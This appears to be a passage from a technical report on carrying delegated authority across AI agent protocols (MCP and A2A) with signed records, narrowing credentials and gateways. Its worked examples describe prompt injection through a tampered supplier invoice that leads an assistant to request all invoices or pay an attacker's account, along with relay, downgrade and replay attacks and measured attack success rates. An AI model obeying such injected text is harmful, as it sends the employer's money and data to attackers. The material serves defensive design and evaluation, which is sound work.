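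Refresh tokens let a client obtain new access tokens without another login. MCP requires authorization servers to replace refresh tokens regularly for public clients, which can't store a secret securely. The Agentic AI Foundation gives a desktop assistant as an example of a public client.

MCP forbids a server from passing along a token it receives. The server must obtain a separate token, which need not identify the employee. A company can add the employee's identity by combining MCP with token exchange, but other companies' servers won't necessarily read it.

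Lotfi and colleagues propose that A2A carry a signed record of the original user and every agent in the chain. A paused task would have to include this record when it requested authorization, and the resulting credential would work only for one recipient and one sender. They argue that these rules belong in A2A itself, because a single agent that ignores them breaks the chain for every agent after it. The drawbacks are that every agent would have to be updated and each company would reveal to the others which agents it uses.

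### A properly issued token in a compromised bridge

Suppose a company adopts all four remedies. The assistant holds a new token that names the invoice database, works only with the assistant's key and records that the assistant acts for the employee. The database accepts a request if

issuer trusted ∧ audience = database ∧ signer = token's key ∧ proof fresh ∧ request within scope

None of these conditions depends on what the employee asked for. All five are true if an attacker takes over the assistant's software and requests every invoice, or if a sentence in a supplier's document causes the assistant's language model to make the same request. The second case is a confused deputy attack. Neither is a relay, because the assistant is the right holder of the token and sends it to the right server.

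Fett and colleagues acknowledge that, even with DPoP and a private key held in hardware that never releases it, an attacker who runs code inside the client can still have requests signed while the client is online. An attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need to run code, because the assistant signs the request as part of its normal work.

Narrower permissions reduce the damage an attacker can do with a relayed token. AGNTCY argues that when authority belongs to an agent rather than to a task, the agent can pursue a legitimate goal by illegitimate means. A token that lets the assistant read one supplier's invoices for ten minutes is much less useful to an attacker than one that gives access to the whole database all day. However, narrower tokens require more requests to the authorization server and, if a person has to approve each request, more interruptions.

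## What a translating layer would have to check

A token that lets the assistant read one supplier's invoices for ten minutes works well over MCP, but when the assistant delegates over A2A, those limits are lost unless something carries them across. Anbiaee and colleagues propose that any layer between the protocols translate identity, capability (what the sender may do) and provenance into a minimal common form. The layer would also bind each message to its protocol context to prevent relay and downgrade attacks. The proposal is one sentence long and doesn't specify any fields.

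### A common record

One possible design extends the signed approval from the earlier payment example. The company's approval service signs most of the fields once, and each agent then adds a signed hop entry to the record for every message it sends.

| Field | In the payment example | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and first agent | The employee; the assistant | Approval service | Payment server |
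| Action | Pay a supplier | Approval service | Payment server, against the tool called |
| Limits | At most 200 euros, to the printing firm's account | Approval service | Payment server, against the amount and account in the call |
| Final recipient | The payment server | Approval service | Payment server |
| Minimum protection | Oldest acceptable protocol versions; no API keys | Approval service | Every receiver |
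| Expiry and serial number | One hour; number 71 | Approval service | Payment server, which stores used numbers |
| Source | The invoice database, with a digest of the invoice | Invoice server | Payment agent's software |
| Hop entry | Sender, receiver, protocol, version, message type, digest of the message | The agent that sends the message | The next receiver; the payment server checks that the entries form an unbroken chain |

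Capability is the hardest of the three to translate. MCP has named tools and token scopes, while an A2A card describes an agent's skills. If c is a permission under one protocol and T(c) its translation, a safe mapping needs

rights(T(c)) ⊆ rights(c)

and the layer should refuse the request if no translation meets this condition. Developers can test a mapping with pairs of messages that differ in one field the receiver has to check, such as a limit of 200 or 2,000 euros. If both messages look the same after translation, the mapping has lost the limit, much as Mahipal's round trip through FIPA-ACL lost the login token.

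### The altered invoice again

With the record in place, the earlier attack on the printing firm's invoice goes like this:

1. The employee approves a payment of up to 200 euros. The approval service takes the firm's account number from the company's supplier records and signs its fields.
2. The assistant fetches the invoice over MCP. The attacker has changed the amount to 1,800 euros and replaced the account number. The invoice server's signature is valid anyway, because the attacker made the change inside the database.
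3. The assistant sends the invoice and the record to the payment agent over A2A, with a hop entry.
4. The payment agent reads the false details off the invoice and calls the payment tool over MCP. It passes on the record with a hop entry of its own.
5. The payment server finds valid signatures and an unbroken chain. It then compares the call with the limits, finds that both the amount and the account are wrong, and refuses to pay.

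The payment server's refusal did not depend on either language model detecting a problem. The server would also refuse a legitimate bill for 230 euros, and the employee could then approve the higher amount. As with the simpler signed approval, the two companies have to set this up together beforehand.

The record would stop some attacks completely and others only in part:

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
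| **Confusion:** an attacker's server offers a payment tool with the same name | The attacker can't use the record, which is for the genuine server, but may still see the invoice |
| **Confusion:** a note in the invoice tells the assistant to pay someone else | The assistant may obey; the payment server refuses |
| **Downgrade:** someone hides the newer version or the OAuth login | The receiver refuses anything below the minimum |
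| **Downgrade:** someone uses an old route that doesn't ask for a record | The attack succeeds until the operator closes the route |
| **Relay:** someone copies the record to a second bank | The bank finds another recipient in the record and refuses |
| **Relay and replay:** someone presents the record again at the payment server | The server has already stored the serial number |

A model can still misread genuine text. Suppose the printing firm sends a credit note for 180 euros, meaning the firm owes the company money, and the payment agent mistakes it for a bill. The amount, account and signatures would all pass the checks. An attacker who raises a genuine bill from 180 to 199 euros also stays within the limit. The record controls only payments, so it wouldn't stop an agent from revealing an invoice to the wrong party.

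The layer can also be compromised. Someone who stole the approval service's signing key could approve any payment, and an attacker who controls the payment server could ignore the record. But a compromised assistant could do no more at the payment server than the employee had approved. The design moves trust from agents that read untrusted text to ordinary software that doesn't have to interpret it.

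### Three places for the checks

A company could put these checks in a gateway that all traffic passes through, in the agents and servers at each end, or in a credential that travels with the request and whose permissions its holders can reduce but not expand.

| | Central gateway | Endpoints | Narrowing credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it must see | All traffic, decrypted, under both protocols | Its own messages, and proof of who sent them | The final request and every limit added on the way |
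| What happens if it fails | An outage stops all work; a break-in exposes every connection | The damage starts at one agent or server | With a stolen root key, a thief can issue any credential |
| Partial adoption | Covers the company's own traffic and nothing beyond it | Works only between parties that both support it | Works wherever the final service demands it; other services need a proxy |

### Gateways

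A gateway is the quickest option to introduce because agents and servers need few changes. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends one as the single point of enforcement, but warns of added delay, more complex operations and a single point of failure. Agents must also be unable to bypass it. *Mandato* (2026), an MCP proxy, is designed so that tool servers accept connections only from the proxy's own certificate. A company can impose that rule on its own servers, but in the payment example the last call runs between another company's agent and that company's server, so it does not pass through the employer's gateway.

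*Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a production gateway that translates between protocols so that agents can reach older services, and checks logins in both directions. The paper's main results concern scale and speed.

The best measurements of attacks cover MCP gateways that don't translate. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them. Four "flattened" gateways give the model every tool at once, with the server's name in front of each tool's name. Three "hierarchical" gateways let the model search for tools as it needs them.

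With GPT-5.4, indirect attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time behind flattened gateways and 30.9% behind hierarchical ones. Agents completed almost the same share of ordinary tasks with both types (87.2% and 85.1%). Nearly all of the difference in attack success came from malicious text in the tools. In a breakdown with GPT-5.1, such attacks succeeded 41–52% of the time behind flattened gateways and about 16% behind hierarchical ones. In the same breakdown, the type of gateway made little difference to attacks hidden in the data that tools returned, so neither design would offer much protection against a hostile sentence in an invoice. Each figure comes from a single run.

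Delay depended mostly on the number of tools. With no irrelevant tools added, tasks took 20.8 seconds behind flattened gateways and 30.1 seconds behind hierarchical ones. With 1,500 added, they took 64.1 and 38.7 seconds, respectively.

A permission check adds very little delay. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), a simple access list added at most 0.1 milliseconds to an MCP workflow that took about 2.3 milliseconds. ChainCaps, a stricter policy that ran inside the server, added 7 to 8 milliseconds. It stopped sensitive data from being copied out, but also blocked an unrelated note and a legitimate private copy. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) describes a proxy that hides forbidden tools from the model, and reports that the added delay is negligible compared with the model's response time.

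### Checks at the endpoints

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an extension to MCP. Each server gets a certificate listing what it may do, and each message carries an authentication code, a timestamp and a single-use number. The client labels prompts that come from a server and asks the user before data moves from one server to another.

They tested it as an add-on to the client in 847 attack scenarios, with five MCP servers and three models from 2024:

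| Attack | Success with plain MCP | Success with AttestMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in retrieved content | 47.8% | 18.4% |
| Manipulated tool responses | 52.1% | 14.2% |
| Attacks that spread between servers | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Prompts sent by a server to the client's model | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| **Overall** | **52.8%** | **12.4%** |

The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds per message, or 2.4 once the client had stored the server's certificate.

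The 8.7% success rate for attacks between servers looks too low. In a separate comparison in the same paper, AttestMCP's default setting, which asks the user before data moves between servers, reduced the rate only to 31.7%. The 8.7% figure matches the strict setting, which forbids all data movement between servers and cut the share of completed tasks from 94.2% to 61.8%. The overall figure may therefore reflect a setting that a bridge could never use, because its job is to move data between parties. The tests also assume that users read every permission request carefully. The last type of attack matters less now, because the July 2026 revision of MCP forbids unsolicited requests from servers.

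*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a nearly identical drop, from 53.7% to 12.4%, for a larger module that includes AttestMCP. The result shouldn't count as independent confirmation because the figures are so close and the designs have so much in common.

To handle partial adoption, AttestMCP lets a client accept unsigned servers with a warning, ask the user about each one, or reject them all. If a server that once presented valid credentials stops doing so, the client warns the user, which makes a downgrade harder to hide. This warning doesn't help against a malicious server that never had credentials. Maloyan and Namiot expect that if most servers stay unsigned, most users will choose to accept them all. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), which proposes another way to certify MCP servers, argues that a certificate format adopted by one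 vendor protects only that vendor's "island".

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) combines two kinds of endpoint check. A behaviour certificate lists the tools and files an agent may use, and ordinary code enforces it. Signed prompts and special tags mark where trusted text ends, but the tags, like the labels Han tested, work only if the model follows them. Neelou and colleagues say the design avoids added delay, but the paper has no evaluation section to support this.

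None of these endpoint results comes from a bridge between two agent protocols.

### A credential that its holders can only narrow

A narrowing credential relies on a function that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. One type, the macaroon, uses HMAC, which turns a secret and a piece of text into a short code. Suppose the approval service has a secret K and issues a credential for request 71:

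- s₀ = HMAC(K, "request 71")
- s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "at most 200 euros")

The assistant receives the two texts and s₁, but neither K nor s₀. It adds a limit of its own before delegating, and the payment agent adds another before it passes the job to a helper:

- s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "only the printing firm's account")
- s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "at most 180 euros")

The helper receives all four texts and s₃. It can't remove the last limit because that would require s₂, which it can't compute from s₃. It can add "at most 500 euros", but the final check enforces every limit in the list, so it can pay at most min(200, 180, 500) = 180 euros. Each agent narrows the credential without contacting the approval service.

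The final check recomputes the chain from K, so the payment server must either hold K, which would let it forge credentials, or ask a party that does. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) has a central login service check every final request, and acknowledges that this makes the service a single point of failure.

Their prototype connects its agents through A2A. Adding one limit took 0.01 milliseconds, against 0.30 for getting a new token through token exchange, and the total delay along a chain of agents was about half as long. These savings hardly matter yet, because a complete request took 10.8 seconds on average and the language models took about 10 of those. None of the three experiments included an attack, and the design assumes that the agents' own code is honest. A malicious agent could quietly forward its credential to someone else. For services that don't accept macaroons,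 the team built an MCP proxy that checks the credential and translates the request. This makes partial adoption possible but brings back a gateway that someone has to protect.

CAPMAS also chooses the initial permissions from the wording of the user's request. Limited to 10 of the 1,217 permissions, it granted everything the task needed in 90.9% of cases, and the remaining requests would have failed. On average, three-quarters of the permissions it granted were unnecessary.

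The closest existing design to the common record is the Agent Identity Protocol. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) defines a single token that travels in a web header over MCP and in the task's metadata over A2A. Public-key signatures let a server check a token without being able to forge one. The root signs the first block, and each agent signs the block in which it delegates. In one example, an orchestrating agent may use any tool and spend $5.00. It gives a research agent two tools and $0.50, and the research agent gives a helper one tool and $0.10. Each block must include the reason for the delegation, and the last block can include the result.

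Veski and colleagues rejected public-key chains partly because their version, which wrapped each token inside the next, grew to nearly 2 MB after 25 delegations. Prakash's tokens add blocks side by side and grow by only 340–380 bytes per delegation, so the wrapping caused the growth rather than the public keys.

AIP added 0.22 milliseconds to an MCP call on a single machine. When one agent delegated to another, it added 2.35 milliseconds to a total of 2.7 seconds. It rejected all 600 test attacks, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each. Ordinary signed tokens also stopped four of the six. Prakash hasn't yet tested the A2A part in production between organisations.

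AIP also lacks some of what the payment example needs. Its budget is a ceiling for each token, and the check doesn't add up spending, so an agent with a 50-cent limit could give five helpers 50 cents each. The token fields that Prakash lists include neither the final server nor the protocol in use, so a dishonest server could try to relay a token it received until the token expired. Binding tokens to protocol context would close this gap.

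### Rival drafts for the same job

Several Internet-Drafts from 2026 propose designs for a standard format for delegated authority.

- **March.** Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens*, from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, add a verifiable history of delegations to access tokens.
- **June.** Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, limits both the tools an agent may call and the values it may pass to them. This suits the 200-euro limit well.
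- **July.** Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization*, from Huawei, tie each token to its holder's key, which would stop an agent from quietly passing on a usable copy.
- **August.** Hassan (2026), in *An Attenuated Delegation Profile for Automated Agents*, covers delegation between organisations. The receiver checks every link and rejects the whole chain if one of them widens the authority.
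- **August and September.** Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, lets a receiver confirm offline that authority never grew on the way from a trusted root.

The drafts agree on the main rule, that authority may shrink at each step but never grow. They differ in format, so a payment server that supports one can't necessarily read another. Asor intends to merge their draft with two rival proposals, including Niyikiza's. The IETF lists Niyikiza's draft as an individual submission that isn't yet in any publication stream. A company that adopts one of these formats now may have to replace it.

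### Fewer protocols or better bridges

Much of this work would be unnecessary if agents used fewer protocols. Connecting ten protocols in pairs takes up to 45 bridges. Mapping each one to a common record takes ten mappings, and a single protocol needs none. Merging protocols also removes old routes that attackers could use, as switching off SSLv2 removed the route used in the DROWN attack.

The main objection is that a shared protocol spreads its flaws to every agent that uses it. For example, every A2A agent inherits the rule that leaves a context without an owner, unless its operator adds a check. The same applies to a common record, which is itself a shared protocol. AIP supports only one signature method, Ed25519, so attackers cannot force the parties to use a weaker one. But if someone broke Ed25519, attackers could forge AIP tokens over both MCP and A2A.

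Variety is a weaker defence than it sounds, though, because the five organisations in Syed's reports made the same mistake in separate MCP servers. Using one protocol wouldn't fix delegation either, since some security obligations failed even in the AgentThread models that joined a protocol to itself. The 200-euro limit could get lost between two A2A agents as easily as between A2A and MCP.

Merging therefore makes most sense for protocols that do the same job, as A2A and IBM's Agent Communication Protocol did. MCP and A2A do different jobs, and a combined protocol would still need a way to carry the employee's limit to the payment server. A common record seems the better choice for that pair, provided its designers plan how to replace it. Each signature method needs a successor and a date after which receivers refuse the old method. Otherwise weak versions of the record could stay in use,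 as SSLv2 did.
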